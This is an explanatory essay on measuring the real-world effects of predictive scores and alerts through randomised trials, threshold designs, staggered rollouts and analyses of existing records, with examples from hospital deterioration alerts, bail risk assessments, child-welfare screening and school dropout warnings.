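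The other large trial with deaths as its outcome tested a warning based on the electrocardiogram (ECG). *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports on 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, against 4.3% of the controls, a hazard ratio of 0.83 (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The benefit was mainly among patients whose ECGs the model rated high-risk, where the ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). For cardiac deaths in that subgroup the ratio was 0.07, but the interval of 0.01 to 0.56 is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 44% to 99%. I would put more weight on the main result, though its interval only just excludes no effect.

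In both trials, greater use of intensive care coincided with fewer deaths. Rossetti and colleagues think earlier transfer gave doctors time to intervene. The results fit that explanation, but the trial did not randomise transfers. Keim-Malpass and colleagues use hours free from clinical deterioration as their main outcome, and they count an emergency transfer to intensive care as deterioration. If a display helps patients by getting them to intensive care sooner, this outcome counts part of the benefit as harm.

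### How many patients a trial needs

Trialists usually choose a sample large enough for 80% power, meaning that if the effect is as large as they suppose, four trials in five will detect it. With the usual 5% risk of declaring an effect that does not exist, the number of patients in each arm is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates in the two arms. For a fall from 0.95% to 0.55%, as in CONCERN, n is about 7,300. For a fall from 0.95% to 0.85% it is about 140,000. The second difference is a quarter of the first, and because the formula squares it, the trial has to be many times larger. One death prevented per 1,000 patients would still be well worth having from software that costs little to run, and few hospital systems could detect it.

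An underpowered trial can also mislead when it finds a statistically significant benefit. Suppose the true fall is from 0.95% to 0.85% and a hospital enrols 7,300 patients per arm. With that many patients, a difference has to reach about 0.31 percentage points to be significant, so any significant benefit the hospital reports will be at least three times the true one.

These figures assume that patients are independent of one another. Patients on the same ward share nurses, equipment and habits, so each additional patient adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the correlation between outcomes of patients on the same ward. CONCERN had about 823 stays per unit. If ρ were 0.001, the 7,300 would become about 13,300, which the trial comfortably exceeded. If ρ were 0.01, it would become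 about 67,000.

Running the trial for longer would not always help. However many patients a ward treats, they provide no more statistical information than 1/ρ independent patients, or 100 when ρ = 0.01. At that value, the 37 units in each arm of CONCERN could have supplied the equivalent of at most 3,700 independent patients, even over a decade. Only adding more units would have raised the power further.

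In the CONCERN preprint's power calculation, Rossetti and colleagues write that the trial could detect a relative difference in mortality of less than 1%. At the death rate in usual care, detecting a relative difference of 1% would take about 16 million patients per arm. The intended figure was probably one percentage point, but that is larger than the entire death rate.

### A risk score shown to a judge

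The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) rates arrested people on the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula combines these ratings with local policy to recommend either cash bail, which requires the person to deposit money to go free, or a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return. Imai, Jiang and colleagues tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff gave the judge a printout of the PSA only if the number was even. Prosecutors could not see which number was coming next, so they could not influence whether the judge received the PSA for a particular case.

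In the 1,891 cases in the interim data, the judge set a signature bond for 705 of 943 people without the printout and 705 of 948 with it. Missed court dates and new arrests hardly differed either. Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA had little overall impact. They also found suggestive evidence that it made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men rated risky.

The printout did influence the judge's decisions, however. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed a slightly updated version of the data and found that the decisions matched the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when the printout was provided (standard error 2.0). With the printout, cash bail against a recommendation of a signature bond fell from 9.4% to 7.4% of cases, while cash bail in line with the recommendation rose from 15.8% to 18.2%.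 These shifts nearly cancel, so the total rate of cash bail barely changed, and an audit that measured only that rate would have missed both.

Whether the changed decisions were better is harder to establish. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as an error if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then offends or misses court, or sets cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Nobody observes how the people with cash bail would have behaved. Writing D = 1 for cash bail and Y(0) = 1 for misconduct under a signature bond, the error rate is

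P(D = 0, Y(0) = 1) + P(D = 1, Y(0) = 0).

We can observe only the first term in the records. But the second equals P(Y(0) = 0) − P(D = 0, Y(0) = 0), and randomisation makes P(Y(0) = 0) the same in both arms, apart from chance, so P(Y(0) = 0) cancels when we subtract one arm's error rate from the other's. We can therefore learn how much the score changed the error rate without knowing the error rate.

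In Imai and colleagues' counts for missed court dates, 23.31% of people with the printout in their case received a signature bond and missed court, and 51.05% received one and appeared. Without the printout, the figures were 23.12% and 51.64%. The change in the error rate is (23.31 − 23.12) − (51.05 − 51.64), or 0.78 percentage points more errors with the score. The 95% interval around this simple estimate runs from about −7 to +8. If the only decisions that changed were those behind the extra 5.6 points of agreement, and each change corrected an error, the error rate would have fallen by 5.6 points, which is still inside the interval. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for the details of each case and call their estimates relatively precise. They also find no significant improvement, but these interim data from one county don't show that the score is useless.

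The trial had no arm in which the PSA decided alone, but its data still put bounds on how well the PSA would have done. When the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge gave one, the outcome was recorded. The outcome of following the PSA is unknown only where the judge disagreed with it, and assuming the best and then the worst about those cases gives a range. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that across this range the PSA alone would have done worse than the judge on new violent crime, largely because it would have set cash bail for more people who would not have offended.

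### A score that social workers did not follow

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial in a US county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss reports of child abuse and neglect. The teams have minutes to decide on each family and investigate about 30%. For a random share of the 4,681 cases, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. Teams didn't have to use the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of these decisions.

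Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases came with the score. An index of harm built from hospital records fell by 0.05 standard deviations, while the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. Grimon and Mills's use of hospital data is a strength of the trial, because the agency's own findings of abuse exist only for cases that the team decided to investigate.

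The improvement came as the teams moved investigations towards children whom the hospital records later showed to be at greater risk of harm, without investigating more of the children with high scores. The teams' written notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the current allegation and recent changes at home. Grimon and Mills also suggest that the workers were judging where a visit would help, which a prediction of foster care does not measure. Text analysis of meeting notes is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, so I would treat this account as a good hypothesis.

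The results on race also need care, because Black children made up only 4% of the sample. With the score available, teams investigated low-scoring Black children at rates closer to those for other low-scoring children, with no detectable increase in harm. The gaps in harm by ethnicity, sex and income halved, but none of those changes was statistically significant.

For legal and practical reasons, Grimon and Mills could not include a trial arm in which the algorithm decided alone. They estimate that the algorithm alone would have done worse than workers who had the score, and so would a rule requiring teams to investigate every child who scored above a threshold. These estimates depend on assumptions that the randomised result does not depend on.

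### The response matters as much as the score

A large pilot reported by Behncke and colleagues in 2009 gave randomly chosen caseworkers access to a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker. Unlike most of the systems described so far, it ranked the options by their estimated benefit to the person, which avoids the problem with targeting by risk. According to Liu and colleagues, the caseworkers largely ignored it. Better targeting can't help jobseekers if their caseworkers don't act on the suggestions.

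Staff can also act on every prediction but have no effective help to offer. Health IT Answers' *Lessons About Clinical AI* (2023) describes a trial in four Swiss hospitals that used the best-known model of readmission risk to guide extra care after discharge. The trial found no benefit. The hospitals may have identified the right patients but given them care that didn't work.

Some trials test the score and a fixed response as a package. The COACH trial, with 5,452 patients who had acute heart failure at ten Canadian hospitals, tied each level of risk to a course of action, including rapid outpatient follow-up for those sent home. Deaths and cardiovascular admissions within 30 days fell. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, a review, contrasts COACH with two trials of score-guided heart care, AGRIS and UKGRIS, that found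 no clear effect, and attributes COACH's success to linking the score with action. That is plausible, but the trials differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it. COACH also can't separate the value of the score from the value of prompt follow-up, which might have helped patients chosen in some other way. Liu and colleagues report that MAAPS, a data-driven advising programme, raised graduation at Georgia State University by seven percentage points in a six-year trial, but that trial has the same limitation because the students got advice as well as predictions.

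A score can also work without a mandated response. *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine* (Moorman, 2022) describes a trial, which it dates to 2011, in which clinicians saw a continuous estimate of risk for premature babies. Keim-Malpass and colleagues report that mortality fell by 20% among more than 3,000 infants. CONCERN likewise left every hospital policy on deteriorating patients unchanged. The nurses and doctors in these trials already knew what to do for a patient who was getting worse, and the scores gave them more time to do it.

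Following a system's recommendations more often does not always improve results. In Dane County, a judge who followed every recommendation would probably have made more errors, and the social workers seem to have done best by using the score as one fact among several. Researchers can find out whether closer compliance would help by recording decisions as well as outcomes. Keim-Malpass and colleagues, for example, plan to compare how soon doctors in each arm order blood cultures, antibiotics or fluids.

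### When one case affects another

A simple comparison between arms assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Trialists call such an effect interference. It can arise when staff learn from the system and apply what they learned to people in the control arm. In Dane County, the same judge decided cases with and without the printout, and may have learned to guess what it would have shown.

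Patients who change wards cause a different problem. Rossetti explains that so many patients moved during CONCERN that the researchers had to drop their planned analysis by unit. They assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of the 12-hour shift in which it occurred. If a patient had the icon for a week, moved to a usual-care unit and died there two days later, the death would count under usual care. Keim-Malpass and colleagues instead stop counting when a patient changes beds, and expect to lose 11% of participants that way or through the two-monthly draw. This avoids attributing events to the wrong group, but if staff move patients because of how ill they are, the patients who remain may no longer be comparable.

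Competition for scarce help is the most serious kind, because it can create an apparent benefit where there is none. Suppose an emergency team can make 20 visits a day and, without alerts, makes ten to each arm. With alerts in one arm, it makes 14 visits there and has only six left for the other. If every visit does the same amount of good, patients in the alert arm do better and control patients do worse than they would have without the trial. The trial shows a clear difference, but installing the alert everywhere would bring no overall benefit, because the team could still make only 20 visits a day. Child protection teams also have a limited number of investigators, so part of the gain for families with a score could in principle have come at the expense of families without one.

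Trialists reply that they can randomise units large enough to have their own staff and budgets. If that requires too many sites, they can randomly assign each site a share of cases that will get the score, say 20% or 80%, and then randomly choose which cases get it. If control patients do worse at the 80% sites than at the 20% sites, the alerts are diverting help from them. This design has less statistical power because it has to estimate a second effect from the same patients.

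### Consent and the hidden score

Rossetti and colleagues obtained a waiver of consent for CONCERN, as did Keim-Malpass and colleagues for their trial, citing its minimal risk. Trialists argue that a trial can count deaths and still be minimal risk, because the relevant risk is the one the research adds. Control patients get the care they would have had anyway, and a hospital could have switched the display on for everyone without asking patients. Requiring individual consent would also exclude many people too ill to give it, who are the ones an alert is meant for.

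This defence works best when the output only draws a professional's attention to someone. It is weaker when a person could lose money or freedom because of the output, although in Dane County the judge still made the final decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method requires that arrested people not learn whether the judge saw the score, in case it changes their behaviour. A court can still announce the trial and publish the result, since neither reveals who is in which group.

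Withholding a score is open to objection, because the software may flag a control patient as high risk while staff, who can't see the warning, don't hurry to help. Before a trial, however, nobody knows which group will do better. The PSA tended to recommend harsher treatment than the judge gave, so a defendant whose score stayed hidden may have been better off. Some systems fail, and a hospital that uses an untested alert for every patient is also experimenting on them, without a comparison group that would reveal harm.

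The argument weakens as evidence builds up. A medical trial normally has a rule for stopping early if one arm is clearly doing better, but Rossetti marks the entry on interim analyses and stopping guidelines "N/A" in the reporting checklist for CONCERN. An outside committee that reviewed deaths halfway through could have ended the trial sooner or confirmed that it was too early to tell. A hospital that now wants to test a similar icon has less justification for a control group that gets no icon. It could compare two displays, or compare an icon alone with an icon plus a visit from a senior nurse.

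### Will it work somewhere else?

CONCERN ran in two urban health systems in the north-eastern United States and depends on how nurses there keep records. Rossetti says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would fail without the nurses' judgement. Nurses elsewhere may check patients at different intervals or write less down. They may also chart differently once they know a model uses their notes. To allow for this, the researchers originally planned to update the model every three months, but because of an interim check at the first site, they kept the same version throughout.

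A trial can also provide support that ends when the trial does. On the cardiology floor, research staff will routinely attend ward rounds to bring up the display and answer questions about it, so a hospital that buys the software without those staff may not get the same results. The Dane County trial, as Grimon and Mills point out, evaluates only one judge, so its results may not apply to others.

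To find out whether a result will hold elsewhere, trialists usually add sites and measure how staff respond separately from how that response affects patients. Suppose an alert leads staff to treat ten more of every 100 flagged patients promptly, and this saves one life. In a short pilot at a second hospital, the alert leads staff to treat only four more per 100 promptly. If prompt treatment works equally well there, the hospital can expect to save 0.4 lives per 100 flagged patients. It can make this estimate without waiting for enough deaths to compare. The assumption may be wrong, for instance if the four are obvious cases who would have recovered anyway, but another hospital can at least check it.

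### Experiments without the provider

All of these trials needed an institution willing to hide its own score. Outsiders can run such a trial without the institution's help when the output appears on a screen that the user controls. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did this for search engines with a browser extension that randomly reorders some of a volunteer's search results before they appear and records what the volunteer clicks. Because the order is random, a difference in clicks reflects a result's position and not its quality. They found that results lost a good share of their clicks when moved down the page.

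The experiment measured what Hardt, Mendler-Dünner and a colleague call performative power, which is the largest average change in users' behaviour that a firm could cause by switching to a different algorithm. Suppose the top result normally gets 60 of every 100 clicks, but gets 35 when the extension swaps it with the result below. The firm can then redirect at least 25 clicks in 100. The true figure may be higher, because the firm could make many changes other than swapping two results.

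Performative power measures how large an influence is, not whether it does harm. A search engine that always puts the best result first has a great deal of it, even though this helps users. People who volunteer to install an extension may not search as others do. The method also can't be used when the people affected by a prediction don't control who sees it, as when a judge is shown a defendant's risk score.

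## Natural experiments and before-and-after comparisons

Most organisations switch on a predictive system without randomising anything. An auditor who arrives later can still look for cases that were treated differently for reasons unrelated to their likely outcomes. Alert thresholds create such cases. If a hospital's system sends an alert at a score of 65, a patient who scores 64.9 is practically the same as one who scores 65.1, but only the second sets off the alert. Comparing outcomes before and after the system was installed is less reliable, because much else can change in a hospital over the same period.

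### Just above and just below a threshold

A regression discontinuity design estimates an alert's effect from the jump in outcomes at its threshold. The analyst fits a line to the outcomes on each side and extends both lines to the threshold. Suppose that without an alert 30% of patients who score 65 would need emergency care, and that this rate rises by two percentage points with each point of the score. Suppose also that an alert for patients who score 65 or more cuts the rate by ten percentage points. At 65, the line fitted below the threshold reaches 30% and the line fitted above it reaches 20%, and the gap is the alert's effect. Comparing everyone above the threshold with everyone below would be misleading, because higher scores mean sicker patients. If scores are evenly spread, patients between 58 and 65 average 23% and those between 65 and 72 average 27%, so the alert would look harmful.

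With S for the score, the analyst estimates

τ = lim(s↓65) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑65) E[Y | S = s],

the average outcome as the score approaches 65 from above, minus the average as it approaches from below. This equals E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S = 65], the effect on patients at the threshold, if both average potential outcomes change smoothly with the score there. They may not if staff can push patients over the line, for instance by measuring blood pressure again until the score reaches 65. Nor may anything else start at 65, such as a rule that moves patients to a bed with closer monitoring.

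The analyst must also choose a bandwidth, which is how far from the threshold to include patients. A wider bandwidth provides more patients to compare, but it makes the two groups less alike and the estimate more dependent on the fitted lines having the right shape.

### A deterioration alert at Stanford

In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) applied this design at Stanford Hospital. They studied the Epic Deterioration Index, which uses 31 measures from a patient's record to score the risk of a sudden decline from 0 to 100. When the score reached 65, an alert prompted the patient's nurse and doctor to meet and work through a checklist of possible causes, but did not require them to change the treatment. Four medical units adopted the alert during 2021 and had admitted 9,938 patients by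 November 2022.

The researchers used each patient's highest score during the stay, up to any emergency. Their main analysis kept the 963 patients who scored within seven points of the alert threshold of 65 and gave more weight to those closest to it. They counted a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest as an escalation. At the threshold, the alert reduced escalations by 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1).

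Several checks supported the comparison. Patients did not bunch on one side of the threshold score of 65, and neither their age nor their burden of other illnesses changed abruptly there. The researchers also ran the analysis on patients whose scores the software had calculated silently. If sicker patients happened to fall on one side of the threshold, a gap should have appeared in this group too, but the analysis found no significant gap.

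An alert that leads to early treatment may stop a patient's score from climbing, which would make the highest score of the stay partly a result of the alert. The silent scores could not reveal this problem. Gallo and colleagues expect any such distortion to hide some of the alert's benefit, because a patient who would have reached 80 but stopped at 66 makes the group just above the threshold sicker than it would otherwise be.

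The interval narrowly excludes zero, but the size of the effect is much less certain than this might suggest. As in an underpowered trial, a statistically significant estimate may well exaggerate the true effect. When the researchers widened the bandwidth beyond nine points, the interval included zero.

It is also unclear whether patients were better off. The death rate fell by an estimated 0.4 percentage points, but the interval ran from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 5.6. The number of escalations depends partly on staff decisions. A nurse and doctor who have just met about a patient may see no need to call the rapid response team, which lowers the count whether or not the patient has improved.

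*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison covering 362,926 patient encounters, reports that the index was less accurate than NEWS, a simple score that staff can calculate by hand. At their high-risk thresholds, the median warning time was one hour for the index and eight hours for NEWS. The index's mediocre predictions may still have helped at Stanford by prompting a useful meeting. But Gallo and colleagues compared the alert only with no alert, and NEWS followed by the same meeting might have helped more.

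### Accurate predictions in Wisconsin schools

Since 2012, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System has estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked its predictions for about 215,000 students and found an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

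To assign a label, the system adds and subtracts about 0.03 from the student's predicted chance of graduating. The student is high-risk if the higher figure is below 0.785, low-risk if the lower figure is above 0.785, and moderate-risk otherwise. A student with a predicted chance of 0.754 is therefore high-risk, and one with 0.756 is moderate-risk. The state advises schools to attend to high-risk students first, so if their help works, students just below that boundary should graduate at a higher rate than students just above it.

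| Change of label | Effect on graduation (percentage points) | 95% interval | Students near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |

In a version from spring 2023, Perdomo and colleagues called the system accurate but ineffective. Their September revision says the system may have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, which fits these intervals better. To have an 80% chance of being detected, the true effect of the high-risk label would have to be almost ten points. About 17 in 100 moderate-risk students fail to graduate on time, so the label would have to prevent more than half of those failures. A gain of 4.8 points would be well worth having, since it is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th.

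Lack of use can't fully explain the weak result. About a third of districts did not log in during a typical year, but the main analysis excluded districts that never logged in. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to help students effectively once they were labeled.

The researchers also question whether schools need individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as class averages and local income. Of the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time in the first group and 68% in the second. If help raised every student's chance of graduating on time by five percentage points, it would produce the same number of extra graduates in either group, but the researchers did not test whether help works equally well for both. Targeting by school would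 also overlook struggling students in strong schools.

### Everyone far from the threshold

The effect estimated at the alert threshold may not hold for patients whose scores are further from it. At Stanford, more than half of the patients who reached the threshold of 65 had a highest score above 72, so the main analysis excluded them. Gallo and colleagues suggest that staff may recognise the sickest patients without an alert, while patients with low scores have little to gain from one. They propose moving the threshold and repeating the analysis. For example, if the hospital set the threshold at 55 for six months and then at 75, it could estimate the effect at each.

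In Wisconsin, students at the boundary are more likely to graduate than most students labelled high-risk. The label might do more for a student with a 50% chance of graduating, who has more room to improve, or it might do less if that student needs help the school can't provide.

The design also misses any effect shared by people on both sides of a threshold. If a school responds to the scores by offering tutoring to everyone, graduation rates may rise throughout the school without any jump at the threshold. If the school instead diverts help from moderate-risk to high-risk students, the estimate will be too large, as it would be in a trial, because the jump includes what moderate-risk students lose as well as what high-risk students gain.

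### Switching on one hospital at a time

To learn the effect of having a system at all, an auditor needs places that don't have it. A staggered rollout temporarily provides them. Suppose mortality falls from 20% to 16% at a hospital that has just installed an alert, and from 19% to 17% at one still waiting for it. The estimated effect is (16 − 20) − (17 − 19), a fall of two percentage points. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. The estimate is correct if mortality at both hospitals would have changed by the same amount without the alert. In an ordinary rollout, managers choose which hospitals go first, and they may start where staff are keenest to improve, so mortality there might have fallen faster anyway. A stepped-wedge trial randomizes the order instead.

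Escobar and colleagues evaluated Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor using its rollout across 19 hospitals. In this system, nurses at a remote centre review hourly risk scores. Among 43,949 hospitalisations that triggered an alert, or would have if the system had been running, the adjusted risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the system (interval 10% to 22%; summarised in Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*).

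A ward-by-ward rollout has the same problem as a trial in which the same staff treat both groups. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* sets out a plan for introducing Epic's index in six units of an American hospital. It notes that nurses spend most of the day in one unit while doctors move among many.

The RWJBarnabas group in New Jersey introduced the same index at its main academic hospital and then at ten others. In a study of 23,132 high-risk patients, mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6% (RWJBarnabas Health, 2026). The 11 hospitals ranged from large academic centres to community hospitals that train no doctors, according to *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026), so the result does not depend on a single kind of hospital.

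Part of the fall in mortality reflects a change in the patients. The odds of death fell 24% in the raw figures, but 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk. An 18% reduction in the odds would lower mortality from 23.1% to about 19.8%, a fall of 3.3 points instead of 4.5.

Even the adjusted figure could be too large if the hospitals used the score to decide who counted as high-risk. Suppose 23 of 100 high-risk patients die. Then nurses learn about the score and record vital signs more often, which adds 24 milder patients to the group, all of whom survive. Mortality falls from 23% to 18.5% (23 of 124), although the alert has saved nobody. Risk adjustment would remove this error only if it captured how mild the extra cases were. Counting deaths among all admitted patients would avoid the problem.

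Alerts went straight to rapid response teams, and the share of high-risk stays with a call to these teams rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. If the additional calls alone explained the adjusted fall in deaths, about one in four of them would have to have prevented a death. That seems high, though teams may also have arrived sooner at patients they would have seen anyway. RWJBarnabas Health credits a combination of training, greater awareness, on-screen alerts and calls to the teams, so its figures are better evidence for the whole programme than for the score.

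In their Stanford study, Gallo and colleagues counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, while at RWJBarnabas in New Jersey the alerts were meant to prompt such calls. An auditor who looked only at calls would conclude that the same index had helped patients at Stanford and harmed them in New Jersey.

### Fast and slow responders

When every hospital already has an alert, researchers sometimes compare patients by how staff responded to it. Adams and colleagues did this for the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert that asks staff to confirm it, using 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had identified at five hospitals. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) reports that when staff dealt with the alert promptly, patients got antibiotics about 1.8 hours sooner and mortality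 was lower.

Patients whose alerts get a prompt response may differ from the others in ways that affect survival. Suppose 100 patients have obvious symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and another 100 have vague symptoms and a 20% risk. Staff respond promptly to 80 of the first group and 30 of the second, and the speed of their response doesn't change anyone's risk.

| | Patients | Expected deaths | Mortality |
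|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt response | 110 | 14 | 12.7% |
| Slow response | 90 | 16 | 17.8% |

Prompt responses to alerts appear to cut mortality by more than a quarter, but this comparison may be biased. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences between patients, but vague symptoms are hard to record. Well-staffed wards may both answer alerts sooner and give better care in general. Patients who die before anyone responds can only be counted in the slow-response group. The bias could also make the benefit look smaller than it is, if staff respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death.

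Even with perfect adjustment, the comparison would show only the benefit of responding promptly to TREWS, not of installing it, because every patient in the comparison had the alert.

### Before and after

A simple before-and-after study has no comparison group. Boussina and colleagues reported a 17% relative fall in deaths after the introduction of a deep-learning alert for sepsis. Taj and colleagues note that the analysis used a Bayesian counterfactual model, in which researchers use earlier data to forecast what would have happened without the alert, then compare the forecast with the actual outcomes.

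The forecast matters because mortality may already have been falling. Suppose sepsis mortality was 12% when a hospital installed an alert and had been dropping by half a percentage point a year. If it is 10% two years later, half of that fall would have happened anyway. A forecast based on the old trend can't account for a new treatment protocol, a change in staffing or the end of a pandemic wave. Hospitals may also buy an alert after an unusually bad year, in which case deaths would probably have fallen the next year without it.

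An auditor can test some of these explanations. If deaths from conditions that the alert does not cover fell by as much as deaths from sepsis, something else was probably responsible. An abrupt drop in sepsis deaths in the week of installation is better evidence that the alert worked than a gradual decline over a year, and a return to the earlier death rate during a long software outage would be better still. The hospital should give the auditor a dated list of its other changes, because patient records seldom contain this information.

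### Bail reform and a police list

New Jersey's 2017 bail reform introduced an algorithmic risk assessment for defendants and reduced the use of cash bail. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention has since fallen by 67%, but warn that the effect of such tools is difficult to separate from that of wider reforms, including changes in how prosecutors work.

Several modest changes can multiply into a large one. If arrests fell by 30%, the share of arrested people who were detained by 40%, and the average time in jail by 20%, the number in jail would fall by about two thirds (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.34). The risk score might have affected only the share detained, which limits on cash bail would also have affected. A before-and-after comparison is more useful for judging the reform as a whole, though an auditor would also want to know whether defendants returned to court and whether crime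 changed.

New Jersey could have isolated the score's effect by introducing the new bail rules everywhere but the score in only some counties, much as the Dane County trial provided the score in only some cases.

In 2013, police in Chicago piloted a list of 426 people whom a program had rated most likely to be involved in a shooting. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions Put into Practice*, matched them with similar people who were not on the list. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

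The higher arrest rate has at least two explanations. Detectives may have treated the list as a source of suspects, or people on it may have been involved in more shootings than their matches. Matching removes only differences that appear in police records, and when a list contains the people at highest risk, few similar people remain to compare them with. Arrests are also a poor measure of shootings when the list can affect whom the police arrest. The finding on victims is easier to interpret because being shot does not depend on whom the police suspect, and it provides no evidence that the list protected the people on it.

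### How the results compare with trials

Non-randomised studies of hospital alerts have not produced larger estimates than randomised trials. In the non-randomised studies, deaths fell by 16% at Kaiser and 17% with the deep-learning alert, and the odds of death fell by 18% at RWJBarnabas. In the randomised trials, deaths fell by 17% with the electrocardiogram alert and about 36% with CONCERN. This agreement is weaker support for the non-randomised studies than it looks, because hospitals have little reason to publish results when deaths rise after a rollout. Taj and colleagues reviewed nine studies of AI decision support in internal medicine. All three non-randomised studies reported fewer deaths, but only one of the six randomised trials did. However, some of those six trials were not designed to measure deaths.

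Both randomised and non-randomised studies have found that sepsis alerts speed up treatment, but the size of the effect varies. In the randomised trial by Tarabichi and colleagues, as Taj and colleagues report it, patients got antibiotics after 2.3 hours with the flag and pharmacist notification, and after 3.0 hours with standard care. This difference of 0.7 hours is less than half the 1.8 hours in the non-randomised TREWS comparison. The systems differ, but one would expect a larger difference in the TREWS comparison if staff who answer alerts quickly also order antibiotics quickly.

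Randomised trials of school warning systems give no more reason for confidence than the Wisconsin study. Perdomo and colleagues describe one with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, in which chronic absence fell slightly after a year but suspensions and low grades did not change. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial ran long enough to follow new ninth-graders to graduation, whereas the Wisconsin study does estimate the effect on graduation, though imprecisely.

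The results differ most for bail, where detention fell by 67% in New Jersey but cash bail barely changed in Dane County. The two results are compatible because New Jersey changed its law and court practices statewide, while Dane County gave one judge an extra document.

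## Estimating effects from existing records

Often an auditor has only a database of past cases, with no trial, staggered rollout or convenient threshold to use. Even with millions of rows, the database may not reveal the system's effect, because the organisation's own decisions determined which outcomes it could record. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evidence for judging a new system comes from the decision process that people hope to improve.

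### Missing and altered outcomes

Past decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome. A jailed defendant cannot miss court, and an applicant refused a loan cannot default on it. Researchers call this problem selective labels, where a "label" is a recorded outcome.

Suppose 100 defendants look identical in a court's records. Sixty have relatives in the courtroom who will make sure they return, and 10% of these would miss court if released. Half of the other 40 would. The judge notices the relatives, releases the 60 and jails the 40, and six of the 60 miss court. A model trained on the court's records gives all 100 defendants a 10% risk. An accuracy audit finds the model calibrated, because 10% of the defendants with known outcomes missed court. If the court then released everyone with a predicted risk below 15%, it would release all 100, and 26 would miss court. An auditor could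 not predict that number from the records alone, because they would be the same if all 40 jailed defendants had been certain to return.

Better records would not necessarily help. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when no relevant fact is missing from the data. If a clerk had recorded which defendants came with relatives, the auditor would know why the judge jailed the 40 but would still have no outcome for anyone who came to court alone.

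In other settings every case has an outcome, but the decision has changed it. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, imagine a model that predicts which pupils will fail an exam without a tutor. It correctly identifies 20 boys and 20 girls, but the tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only the boys attend. The boys all pass and the girls all fail. The records then show 20 false alarms among boys and none among girls, so a fairness audit would fault the model for errors it did not make.

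### Proxy outcomes

Even a complete record may hold the wrong outcome. US health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm that predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for how ill they would be. Black patients had less access to care, so they tended to cost less than equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those given extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

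An audit that checked only how accurately the scores predicted cost would have missed the racial disparity. Liu and colleagues note that the scores looked well calibrated across racial groups when researchers checked them against cost, and that the disparity appeared only when the researchers used more direct measures of health. They add that the choice to predict cost came less from naivety than from the data hospitals record, much of which exists to support billing.

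Courts have a similar problem with re-arrest, which depends on the police as well as the person arrested. This can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Suppose 30 of 100 people on ordinary release commit a new crime and the police catch 40% of them, making 12 re-arrests. A supervision programme cuts the number who offend to 25, but officers watch these people more closely and catch 60%. Re-arrests rise to 15, so the programme appears to increase crime even though it reduced it. If the police had caught 40% in both groups, re-arrests would have fallen from 12 to 10, and the auditor would have found the correct proportional reduction of one sixth.

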